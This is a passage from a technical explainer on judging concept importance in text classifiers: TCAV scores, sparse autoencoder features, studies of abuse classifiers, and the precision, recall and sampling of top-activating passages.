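The mean and the TCAV score don't distinguish the two concepts, but dropping the top five passages does. A's mean stays the same, while B's falls almost to zero. B's TCAV score also depends on the signs of its tiny values, which barely affect its mean. If those 995 values were −0.0001 instead, B's mean would still be 0.10, but its TCAV score would fall from 1.0 to 0.005.

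Soft votes handle this case better. With $\alpha = 10$, concept A scores 0.84 and concept B scores 0.50, whichever sign the tiny values have. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores only 0.54, so a reader needs to know $\alpha$ to interpret the result. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for $\alpha$. One matches TCAV's average over many runs, and the other makes each vote the probability that the passage's true sensitivity is positive.

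A concept with a low effective number can still be important. If the five passages are letters containing real threats, concept B may have decided how the classifier labelled each of them. But concept B's score depends on those five passages, which a reader can check in a few minutes. No five passages matter that much to concept A's score, since each supplies only a thousandth of the total.

The formula works only when the contributions have the same sign. If five passages contribute 20 each and four contribute −20 each, the sum is 20 and the sum of squares is 3,600, which gives an effective number of 0.11. An analyst with mixed contributions should compute the number separately for the positive and the negative ones.

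### Averaging over all texts or only over some

An analyst who averages effects also has to choose which texts to include. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive in most texts, and removing it from those texts changes nothing. If $p$ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, then

$$\text{average effect over all texts} = p \times \text{average effect where the feature is active}$$

If concept B were a feature active only in its five passages, its average effect would be 20 where it is active and 0.10 overall. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) call the first figure conditional importance and the second global importance. They take the distinction from causal inference, where researchers report a treatment's effect on a whole population separately from its effect on the people who received it. They are concerned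 that a global average undervalues a feature that is rarely active but influential when it is.

Le Bail and colleagues developed ClassifSAE, a method for extracting concepts from a text classifier. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's representation of one token from each text in the classification dataset. For BERT, this is the classification token. At the same time, it trains a small second classifier to reproduce the original model's labels from only a subset of the features, which gathers the features that matter for the labels into that subset. It also penalizes any feature active in more than a chosen share of the texts, which they set at 10%.

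To measure a feature's effect, they set its activation to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the representation and run the rest of the classifier. They record the change in accuracy, whether the label flips, and how far the class probabilities move. These measurements all start from the reconstruction rather than the original representation. In BERT, the reconstruction preserved about 98% of the predicted labels, so using it in place of the original matters little there.

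Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with a standard sparse autoencoder and three other ways of extracting concepts, each limited to 20 concepts. The first two columns below give their results for BERT, averaged over four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. The last column multiplies these two averages, which gives only a rough estimate of global importance because the product isn't computed for each concept.

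| Method | Labels flipped where the concept is active | Share of texts where it is active | Estimated labels flipped over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 39.2% | 11.6% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 37.6% | 2.5% |
| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 20.4% | 0.4% |

ClassifSAE ranks second by conditional importance and fourth by the estimate of global importance. Much of the difference comes from the penalty on frequent features, which keeps each concept active in only about a tenth of the texts. HI-Concept leads on both measures, as expected, because it is trained to find concepts that change the prediction.

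The conditional average suits a moderator who asks what happens to messages that contain a threat, and the global average suits an auditor who asks how many of the classifier's decisions depend on threats. But the conditional average doesn't show whether the feature was active in five texts or five hundred, so the number of texts should appear next to it.

### Three abuse classifiers and one concept

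Nejadgholi and colleagues introduced TCAV_mag to compare how heavily abuse classifiers rely on a concept. Their main concept was describing a protected group with negative emotion words, such as "disgusting". Such descriptions are often abusive, but people also repeat them to object to them. A classifier that marks every such sentence as abusive has learned a *false global sufficiency*, meaning it treats the concept as enough for the label regardless of context.

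They tested three public classifiers built on RoBERTa: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, each named after its training data. They measured false sufficiency directly on a challenge set of 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of tests for hate speech detection. Half of the sentences are hateful descriptions of a group, and the rest use the same kind of words to condemn hate, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting."

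For each classifier, they computed the accuracy on these sentences at every possible decision threshold and subtracted the area under the resulting curve from 1. A classifier that gives both halves the same distribution of scores is right half the time at any threshold, which yields 0.50. TweetEval scored 0.50, no better than such a classifier, and Civil Comments (0.41) and Jigsaw (0.40) were only somewhat better.

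The measure also penalises a classifier that separates the halves by a narrow margin. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence a probability of 0.99 and every other sentence 0.95 would rank them perfectly but still score 0.48. Nejadgholi and colleagues intend this penalty, because such a classifier works only if someone tunes its threshold carefully.

They then asked whether concept scores would lead to the same conclusion without a challenge set. They built the concept vectors from template sentences that combined a protected group with an emotion word, and computed sensitivities on 2,000 tweets collected with common words. The table gives means, with standard deviations across concept vectors in brackets.

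| Measure | Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| TCAV_dir, concept | 0.67 (0.05) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| TCAV_dir, random concepts | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) |
| TCAV_mag, concept | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| TCAV_mag, random concepts | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.01) |

TCAV_dir gives Jigsaw and TweetEval the same perfect score, although the challenge set shows a clear difference between them. This score is the share of tweets with positive sensitivity, so it can't rise any further once every tweet has it. TCAV_mag separates the two, with 0.15 for TweetEval, far above the value for random concepts, and 0.04 for Jigsaw, which is no higher than random. The deviation of 0.03 describes variation between vectors, not between tweets, so the 0.15 could come from similar sensitivity in every tweet or from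 much higher sensitivity in some of them.

The result for Civil Comments is harder to interpret. Its TCAV_dir of 0.67 did not differ significantly from that of the random concepts, and Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that this classifier may not always represent the concept coherently. The standard deviation of 0.05 fits poorly with that suggestion. It implies that nearly every concept vector gave positive sensitivity for about two thirds of the tweets, while random vectors varied widely. Such a consistent split is a good reason to read some tweets from each side.

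A second experiment tested disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately, with groups such as teachers and football players. TweetEval had the highest false sufficiency and the highest TCAV_mag for all four emotions. Civil Comments always had higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw but a lower TCAV_mag, so the two measures ranked these classifiers in opposite orders. For anger, false sufficiency was 0.35 for Civil Comments and 0.28 for Jigsaw, while TCAV_mag was 0.02 for Civil Comments and 0.05 for Jigsaw. The challenge set had only 80 sentences per emotion, generated from ten templates, so it is a rough standard. Even so, the experiments show that TCAV_mag can identify the worst of three classifiers, but they give little reason to trust it for finer comparisons.

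TCAV_mag also depends on the scale of the raw class scores. Doubling the raw score of a two-class model doubles TCAV_mag but changes no labels at the usual threshold of 0.5. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing classifiers, and warn that a low value does not show that a classifier is free of the fault.

### What significance tests and repeated runs rule out

Any set of texts, even a random one, produces a concept vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, and test the resulting importance scores against 0.5. A vector that captures nothing stable should raise the class score in some runs and lower it in others, and the test should reject it.

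The test cannot detect a vector with the wrong meaning, because every run uses the same concept examples. PAIR's hypothetical "music" vector would point partly towards praise in each of the 500 runs, so its score would be consistently high and the result highly significant. A significant result shows that something in the concept examples affects the class, but not what that something is.

A baseline of 0.5 can also be wrong. Random concepts in the TweetEval classifier had an average TCAV score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over 500 independent runs, the standard error would be about 0.02, so even a random concept would differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid this by comparing each concept with random concepts in the same classifier.

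Averages over many runs can hide large differences between them. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the concept vector due to the choice of random examples falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of those examples. The variance of each passage's sensitivity falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, which they attribute to borderline passages. If a passage's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can change whether the passage counts toward the score, however precise the vector has become. In a linear network all passages have the same sensitivity, so if one is borderline, they all are, and the score can jump between 0 and 1.

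Their text experiments used a BERT classifier for film reviews, with concepts defined by positive, negative and neutral adjectives. At one layer, with vectors from logistic regression, they fitted the variance of the TCAV score as $0.329/N + 0.0226$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. On that curve, increasing $N$ from 10 to 300 lowers the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.15, and no larger $N$ would take it below 0.15. The score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

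How the analyst computes the vector makes a large difference. Wenkmann and Garreau also computed it at the same layer by subtracting the mean of the random examples from the mean of the concept examples. The fitted variance was then $0.449/N$ plus a negligible constant, or a standard deviation of about 0.04 at 300 examples. Borderline passages alone therefore do not explain the plateau. Aslam and colleagues also trace much of the variation to the linear classifier. They recommend SignalCAV instead, which uses the covariance between the representations and their labels. With two groups of texts, SignalCAV points in the same direction as the difference of means.

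Researchers disagree about how to use a fixed supply of random texts. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing it among many runs and averaging the TCAV scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all of it to compute one precise vector and then counting soft votes. They show under a Gaussian model that a suitable $\alpha$ gives the same expected score as repeated runs, with no more variance. Both approaches make the score more repeatable, but they don't make the vector more likely to represent the intended concept. Collecting more concept examples doesn't either. Wenkmann and Garreau found that it steadies the vector, but the examples can still misrepresent the concept.

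Scores also vary between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls two vectors for a concept, taken from different layers, consistent if moving the representation along either one has the same effect on the model's output. Without that consistency, scores for "threat" from two layers may measure different things. In *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), the scores for "dotted" in the class "zebra" averaged 0.46 across the layers of one image network, with a standard deviation of 0.22. At one layer, every concept tested scored high for zebras, including dots and zigzags. An analyst who looked only at that layer could get a significant test result and conclude that dots help the network recognise zebras.

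He and colleagues combine the vectors from all layers into one, which lowers the standard deviation for "dotted" to 0.02. However, they train the combination partly to minimise variation between layers, so lower variation is expected whether or not the new score is more accurate. A simpler precaution is to report the score at several layers and explain how the analyst chose them.

### Feature rankings and massive activations

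Sparse autoencoder features can also be hard to reproduce, and those that seem most important can be the hardest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures a feature's importance as the increase in a language model's prediction error when the feature's activation is set to zero. The paper compares several autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 that differ only in random seed. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one autoencoder had no close match in another, whereas about 27 would lack a match among 50 features picked at random.

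The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values that language models produce for a few tokens in a few positions of the representation. They are so large that in the middle layers of the models tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. An autoencoder has to rebuild that direction, and it can use either one feature or several that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. When several features are used, removing one breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so that feature looks important. A new training run finds a different set of features that rebuilds the same direction.

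Two measurements support this account. When the researchers removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models. The features that together rebuild the direction make up about 1% of active features but had up to 66 times their proportional share of the total importance.

Top-activating passages are of limited help with such features. In one test, a language model described each important feature from passages that activate it, and a second model used the description to predict where else the feature would activate. For Pythia-1.4B, one of the affected models, the predictions scored 0.55 or 0.67 (chance is 0.5), depending on which model wrote the descriptions. After the researchers retrained the autoencoder with the dominant direction removed from its input, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.74.

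The distortion was severe in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, milder in two Llama models and absent from two Gemma 2 models. In the Llama models, the features responsible are active almost only on the marker that opens each text, so their importance depends little on the content of any passage. In Pythia-1.4B, the distortion disappeared at the final layer, where the dominant direction accounted for only 11% of the variation. These models generate text, so the results may not apply to classifiers, especially those whose concepts come from the last layer.

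The result also depends on how the researchers removed a feature. When they replaced its activations with other nonzero values from the same feature, 83% of the top 50 features recurred across training runs in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. A simple correction for an existing autoencoder is to rank only features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is below 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of active features in each model, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recurred. In GPT-2, the new top features had about an eighth of the average effect of the old ones.

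## Which passages to read, and what the top-ranked ones leave out

An importance score can depend on thousands of passages, too many to read. Analysts usually rank the passages by how strongly the concept is present and read the first ten or twenty. Several choices made before the ranking affect what they find, and those top passages leave out most of the texts that the concept vector or feature responds to.

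### From a collection to a list

Top-activating passages are only the highest-scoring texts in the collection the analyst searched. Twenty passages are the top 2% of 1,000 texts but the top 0.002% of a million, so a larger search gives more extreme examples. Some features hardly appear in a given collection. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested automatic labelling on four collections and based some labels on fewer than ten sentences because no others were found that activated the feature. For a classifier, the natural collection to search is the one used to compute the score. If an analyst computed a score for "threat" on complaint letters, threats from film reviews would not show which passages produced that score.

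The analyst also has to decide what counts as one passage. A sparse autoencoder usually gives a value for every token, and someone has to turn those values into a score for a sentence or a document. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, set out the options for images, where regions of a picture take the place of tokens. If $v_1, \dots, v_F$ are the presences at the $F$ positions in an input, then

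$$v^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} v_f, \qquad v^{\text{max}} = \max_{f} v_f$$

As in the earlier example of two menacing letters, the mean favours a concept that is present throughout and the maximum favours a single strong occurrence. Schmalwasser and colleagues also combine the two, using the mean to choose the picture and the maximum to choose the part to show. An analyst could do the same with letters by ranking them by their mean and printing the strongest sentence of each. That works for a menacing tone that runs through a letter, but a long letter with one serious threat would still rank low.

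The maximum is biased towards long documents. Suppose each token without the concept has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a high activation by accident, independently of the others. A 50-token message then has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 500-token article has a 39% chance. Scoring windows of equal length removes this bias. If the concept vector comes from BERT's classification token, there is only one value per text, so the analyst has to find the relevant sentence another way, for example by deleting sentences one at a time and recomputing the concept's presence.

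The next choice is how much of the text to print. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find the context required to activate a neuron. The method cuts a text down to its most strongly activating token, then restores the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value. It also masks each token in turn and records the proportional drop in activation. If masking a token lowers the activation from 8 to 2, that token has an importance of 0.75. The method assumes a model that processes text from left to right, so later words cannot affect an earlier token. BERT uses the words on both sides, so an analyst would have to restore tokens on both sides.

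A fixed window is simpler, but for many features a short one cuts off some of the text that produced the activation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, kept ten tokens on either side of the activating one and checked whether the snippets still activated the feature. They excluded features that activated on fewer than 90% of their snippets. This removed 51% of the features they examined in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and 79% in those with about a million.

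Near-duplicates are a particular problem in news, where many outlets print the same agency report. Ten extracts may come from only three stories, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. An analyst can detect copies by measuring the longest run of tokens that two passages share, as Tian and colleagues did for a different purpose. The analyst can then print one passage from each group and state how many copies it represents. Deleting the copies from the collection is riskier, because the importance score was calculated with all of them included.

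Passages can also be repetitive because of the feature itself. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a labelling pipeline from the research group EleutherAI that sets aside features whose strong activations fall on 20 or fewer distinct tokens. Such a feature probably tracks particular words, so reading many of its passages adds little to reading a few.

### SAEfarer, a tool for text classifiers

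Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer so that analysts can explore a text classifier's sparse autoencoder features inside a programming notebook. An article counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does. The tool lists articles in descending order of their highest token activation, and for each one it prints that token with a short, fixed window of tokens around it.

No one could read examples for all 6,144 features of the news classifier, so SAEfarer ranks the features first. It uses a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts articles by predicted label and true label. The user picks one label of each kind, and the tool sorts features by the share of their activating articles that have this combination. Choosing "business" as the prediction and "science or technology" as the truth brings up features that accompany that mistake. The user can also choose the wildcards "any"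 and "different"; "any" for the prediction and "different" for the truth sorts features by the share of their activating articles that the classifier mislabels.

These percentages don't reflect how many articles activate a feature or how strongly. A feature active in four articles, all misclassified, would rank above one active in 2,000 articles of which 60% were misclassified. The tool lists each feature's activation rate in the same table, so a careful user can spot such cases. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring strength is a limitation and suggest giving higher activations more weight.

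For each feature, SAEfarer also provides a plot that includes the weaker activations. It groups the activating articles by their highest activation and shows the average predicted probability of every class in each group. For the feature that responds to match statistics, the probability of "sports" is high at every level of activation. A brief mention of a score may be enough for the classifier, or articles with match statistics may contain so many other sporting words that the feature makes no difference. A probability that rose with activation would suggest more strongly that the feature affects the prediction, though it would still be a correlation.

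The five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They often asked for the full article, partly to understand a feature and partly to judge the classifier's errors. Some found features with high error rates where the snippets made the classifier's mistake look reasonable. Without the rest of the article, they could not tell whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong. Most also wanted to see every feature that activates on a given text, which SAEfarer does not show. Some doubted the autoencoder because they could not interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with sentences of their own.

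The students found the rankings helpful and rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average. The study had five participants, all of whom already knew the technique, so it can identify gaps in the display but provides little evidence of how well practitioners would do with it.

### Precision and recall

A list of top passages, however well displayed, cannot establish two things that a reader needs to know about a concept. *Precision* is the share of activating passages that contain the concept. *Recall* is the share of passages containing the concept that activate it:

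$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{passages that activate and contain the concept}}{\text{passages that activate}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{passages that activate and contain the concept}}{\text{passages that contain the concept}}$$

A concept vector gives every passage a score, so the analyst has to choose a threshold above which a passage counts as activating. Reading the top-ranked passages measures precision only among the highest scores. It doesn't measure recall, because every passage on the list activated.

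Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the consequence with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat. The table gives the precision and recall of three possible labels. The paper uses the two terms the other way round because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

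| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron cannot tell whether it responds to "pet" or "animal", since both labels fit all three. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo rule out "animal" because they don't activate the neuron, but for the same reason they would never appear in a top-ranked list. Similarly, if a feature in a text classifier responds only to threats of violence, someone reading its top passages could reasonably label it "threat" and then wrongly expect it to respond to threats of legal action.

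### What happens at lower activations

Even precision can look much better among the top-ranked passages than among the rest. SAEfarer lets the user choose a lower range of activations, and Kerrigan and colleagues show two features that look less specific there. Five of the first feature's six top snippets mention nuclear or atomic weapons, and the sixth, "are using 'em as weapons", is too short to show what the weapons are. At lower activations, the feature responds to passages about troops in Afghanistan, a planned attack and failing negotiations, so it seems to respond to international conflict in general. The second feature's top snippets are all about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker ones mention space probes, but also the USS Enterprise and someone who "shuttled".

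Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured this decline for four features of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another model rate about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0, where the label is irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating words. Strong activations almost always fitted the label, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. For example, one feature responds almost exclusively to the Golden Gate Bridge when it is strongly active, but it also responds weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They chose features with simple meanings so that the ratings would be reliable, so the results do not show how steep the decline usually is.

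They suggest that the model may use a weak activation to represent uncertainty or a related idea, that the autoencoder may have separated features imperfectly, or that the label may be slightly wrong in a way that strong examples don't reveal. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same pattern for a feature that predicts the word "board", with many false positives at low activations. It attributes this partly to the autoencoder having too few features, so that ideas without a feature of their own appear as weak activations of several other features.

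Some types of autoencoder suppress weak activations by design, as *Llama Scope* (2024) notes about two of them. It also notes that its labels, which a language model wrote from the 20 highest-activating contexts, may not describe contexts with weaker activations. Kerrigan and colleagues still found the decline when they used a suppressing autoencoder that keeps only the eight strongest features per token.

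Templeton and colleagues argue that the decline matters less than it seems, because the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's output. This is a fair argument for scores that weight passages by activation strength, such as the mean contribution, but not for a ranking like SAEfarer's, which counts an article about a failed negotiation as much as one about nuclear weapons. If most of the articles that activate a feature do so weakly, the percentage used to rank it mostly reflects articles unlike its top examples.

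### Similar texts that do not activate the feature

Measuring recall requires texts that contain the concept, whether or not they activate the feature. Tian and colleagues had a language model write them. They sampled 10,000 features from the roughly one million in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected the ten snippets that activated it most strongly and five more drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be drawn. GPT-4.1-mini received the snippets, with the activating words marked, and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's score was the share of these new texts that activated it.

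Tian and colleagues call this score *feature sensitivity*, but it estimates recall and is unrelated to the sensitivity in TCAV. They left verbal labels out of the instructions because early trials that included them produced fewer texts that activated the feature. The labels were apparently too general. The score therefore tests the feature against its examples and does not depend on how anyone describes them.

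Excluding rare features and those that need longer context left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 were rated highly interpretable, scoring at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test. Most of the 1,347 responded reliably to the new texts, but 82 (6%) activated on at most half of them, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. These fractions are rough because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would activate on half or fewer of its ten about 15% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the 23 features that activated on at most a fifth.

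A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human raters several activating snippets for a feature together with one further text, without saying where it came from. The raters judged 102 such texts:

| Source of the further text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activating text | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
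| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The texts that did not activate the feature looked almost as good as the ones that did, and the raters called only one of the 62 unrelated. The groups are small, and at least one rater was an author of the study, though the raters did not know which group each text belonged to. People could not see the difference between the texts, but the features may still respond consistently to something narrower that people overlooked. Either way, a reader who generalised from the examples would expect activations that do not occur.

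The study probably understates the problem for features that are rare or depend on distant context, because the filters removed most of them. It may also overstate the problem for other features, because in some of the new texts the word that should have activated the feature appeared almost at the start, and those texts failed more often. This may explain three of the eight highly interpretable features that scored zero.

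*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases instead of new texts, counting how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. It studied autoencoders that keep a fixed number $k$ of the highest-scoring features, mainly on GPT-2. In a wide autoencoder with $k = 128$, common features stayed active 96% of the time and rare ones 58%. On a larger held-out set of texts, rare features stayed active 47% of the time.

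They attribute this to competition at the cutoff. In one example, a rare feature ranked 128th, just inside the limit. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning moved the feature to 155th, so it dropped out. Features close to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%. Passages near the bottom of a feature's active range are therefore uncertain both because they fit the label less well and because a small change of wording might remove them from the list.

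The two studies reached different conclusions about what makes recall worse. Tian and colleagues found that recall falls as autoencoders get wider and rises when more features are active at a time. Huang and colleagues found that width alone made little difference and that allowing more active features made rare features less reliable. The studies used different tests and different mixes of features, so neither result settles which autoencoder an analyst should choose.

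### Feature absorption

One well-understood cause of low recall is that a more specific feature can activate in place of a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines a feature of Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words beginning with S. It activates on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A second feature, which detects "short", activates instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part, turning off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

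In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which then stays inactive where it should be active. This happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer active features. Let $p$ be the direction for the general concept and $c$ the direction for the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A representation that contains both is $p + c$. The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly with two active features, one along each direction, or with a single feature along $p + c$. Under the common penalty on the sum of activations, the penalty is 2 for the first solution and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the second, so training favours absorption.

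Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general concept was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a general feature that was active only when the specific concept was absent. That feature has perfect precision, so every passage on its list of examples would be correct, but its recall is 20/25, or 80%.

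In a classifier of complaint letters, a "threat" feature might similarly be inactive on bomb threats because a separate feature covers them. The top passages would all be genuine threats, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a gap. The importance score would also understate how much threats matter, because removing the "threat" feature would not change the scores of letters with bomb threats. A display of all the features active in a letter, which most of the SAEfarer students asked for, would help an analyst notice the separate feature.

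Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested. They measured it only for the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check, so the rate for concepts such as "threat" is unknown. They also found that a linear classifier trained on labelled words identified first letters better than any autoencoder's best-matching feature. Concept vectors learned from examples have this advantage because their training doesn't reward missing some instances of the concept.

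The same pressure can also merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers apples, bananas and pears sharing a single "fruit" direction, and calculates when this is cheaper than a direction for each. Suppose $k$ of the specific concepts are present, each active feature costs $\lambda$, and leaving out what distinguishes one specific concept costs $\alpha^2$. Separate features cost $k\lambda$, and a shared one costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The shared feature is cheaper when

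$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ when two concepts are present and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as the number of concepts grows. A top-ranked list for such a feature might contain only apples if apples activate it most strongly.

### Sampling across the whole range

To find what the top-ranked passages leave out, an analyst can read passages from every level of activation and some that do not activate the concept at all. For example, if a "threat" feature is active in 1,000 of 10,000 letters, the analyst can divide those 1,000 into three groups by activation and read 20 randomly chosen letters from each.

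| Activation | Letters in group | Threats found in 20 letters | Estimated letters with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Medium | 250 | 14 | 175 |
| Low | 700 | 6 | 210 |

The estimated precision is 435 out of 1,000, or 43.5%. This is a *stratified sample*, and the general formula is

$$\hat{P} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\, \hat{p}_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of passages in group $h$, $N$ is their total and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of sampled passages in that group that contain the concept. The weights matter. Adding up the 60 letters without them would give 40 out of 60, or 67%, and reading only the high group would give 100%.

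To estimate recall, the analyst also needs a random sample of the 9,000 letters that do not activate the feature. If 2 out of 100 contain a threat, the feature misses an estimated 180 threatening letters, and its recall is 435 out of 615, or 71%. This estimate is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 100 runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or 22 to 634 missed letters. Even if the 435 were exact, recall could be anywhere from 41% to 95%.

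Mixing top passages with random ones is not enough to test a label reliably. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures of label quality by doubling the set of inputs marked as containing the concept, using random inputs as the additions. This should lower the score from a sound measure. When they sampled inputs uniformly, the correlation between activation and the concept dropped for almost all neurons, but when they drew half the inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and half at random, it dropped for only about 60%. The top examples dominated the calculation because it did not correct for how many of them were in the sample.

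A small uniform sample may contain no example of a rare concept, though, so uniform sampling can require many labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, addresses this for images by sampling informative inputs more often and then correcting for the bias. It weights each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of choosing the input under uniform sampling and $q(x)$ is the probability under the new rule. The rule favours images with high activations in which an automatic model also detects the concept. It needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. A simpler rule based only on activation also beat uniform sampling, so an analyst without an automatic detector can still save work.

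Readers' errors matter more when a concept is rare. The crowd workers in that study were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If 10 out of 1,000 passages contain a threat, readers with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. A majority vote among three independent readers would still leave about 46 false positives. An analyst who finds a few apparent missed threats among hundreds of randomly chosen letters should therefore have someone reread those few.

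*Near misses* are texts that resemble the top passages but lack the concept, or that contain it in an unusual form. They help to locate the concept's boundary with less effort. For "threat", they might include "I will take this to the ombudsman", a quotation from a thriller, and a very polite threat. An analyst can find them by keyword search, write them, or generate them as Tian and colleagues did. Because they are not a random sample, their results should be counted separately and left out of the estimates of precision and recall.

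The choice of passages affects the label as well as its evaluation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in tests on an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, examples from across the whole range of activations produced better labels than the top ones alone. Adding examples beyond about 40 helped little. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that labels based only on top examples are too narrow, while those based on uniformly sampled examples are too broad. In the letters above, a label that fitted all three groups might be no more specific than "angry letter". The analyst should check a label on different examples from those that suggested it.

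The analyst should also set the sampling rule before reading any passages. Suppose only half of a feature's activating passages contain the concept. The chance that five random ones all contain it is 1 in 32. But an analyst who draws 20 sets of five has a 47% chance of getting at least one set where all five do, and could present that set as a random sample. This can't go unnoticed if the analyst first writes down the collection, the unit, the pooling rule, the boundaries between groups, the number of passages from each group and the random seed. It also helps if the readers don't know the activations while they judge the passages.

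### How many passages are enough

If a share $p$ of all activating passages support the claim about a concept, the chance that $n$ random ones all do is $p^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the lowest share that is still compatible with a perfect result, known as the one-sided 95% bound:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random passages read, all supporting | True share is at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
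| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even if ten out of ten passages support the claim, more than a quarter of the rest could still be spurious. To rule out a 5% share of spurious passages, the analyst needs 59 passages with no failures, or 93 if one failure is allowed. With nine supporting passages out of ten, the lower bound on the share that support the claim falls to 61%. These figures hold only if each passage counted as supporting really does support the claim. Reading a passage establishes only that the concept is there. Checking the other two conditions requires editing the passage or its representation.

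This arithmetic does not apply to a top-ranked list, because its passages are not a random sample. The 20 complaint letters with the highest activations would probably all contain threats. Someone who looked up 20 in the table would conclude that at least 86% of activating letters contain threats, but the estimate from all three groups is 43.5%. A longer list would not help until it included letters with weaker activations. The bounds also apply only to the collection the analyst sampled, not to next year's letters.

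The share of passages is the wrong quantity for some importance scores. A mean contribution gives more weight to large contributions, so a reader may prefer to know what share of the total comes from supporting passages. The analyst can estimate that share by drawing passages with probability proportional to their contribution, allowing repeats, provided that all contributions have the same sign. The table then gives a lower bound on the supported share of the score. If contributions averaged 10, 4 and 1 in the high, medium and low groups of letters, letters with threats would make up 43.5% of the letters but supply about 64% of the total.

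## Shared patterns among top passages that mean little

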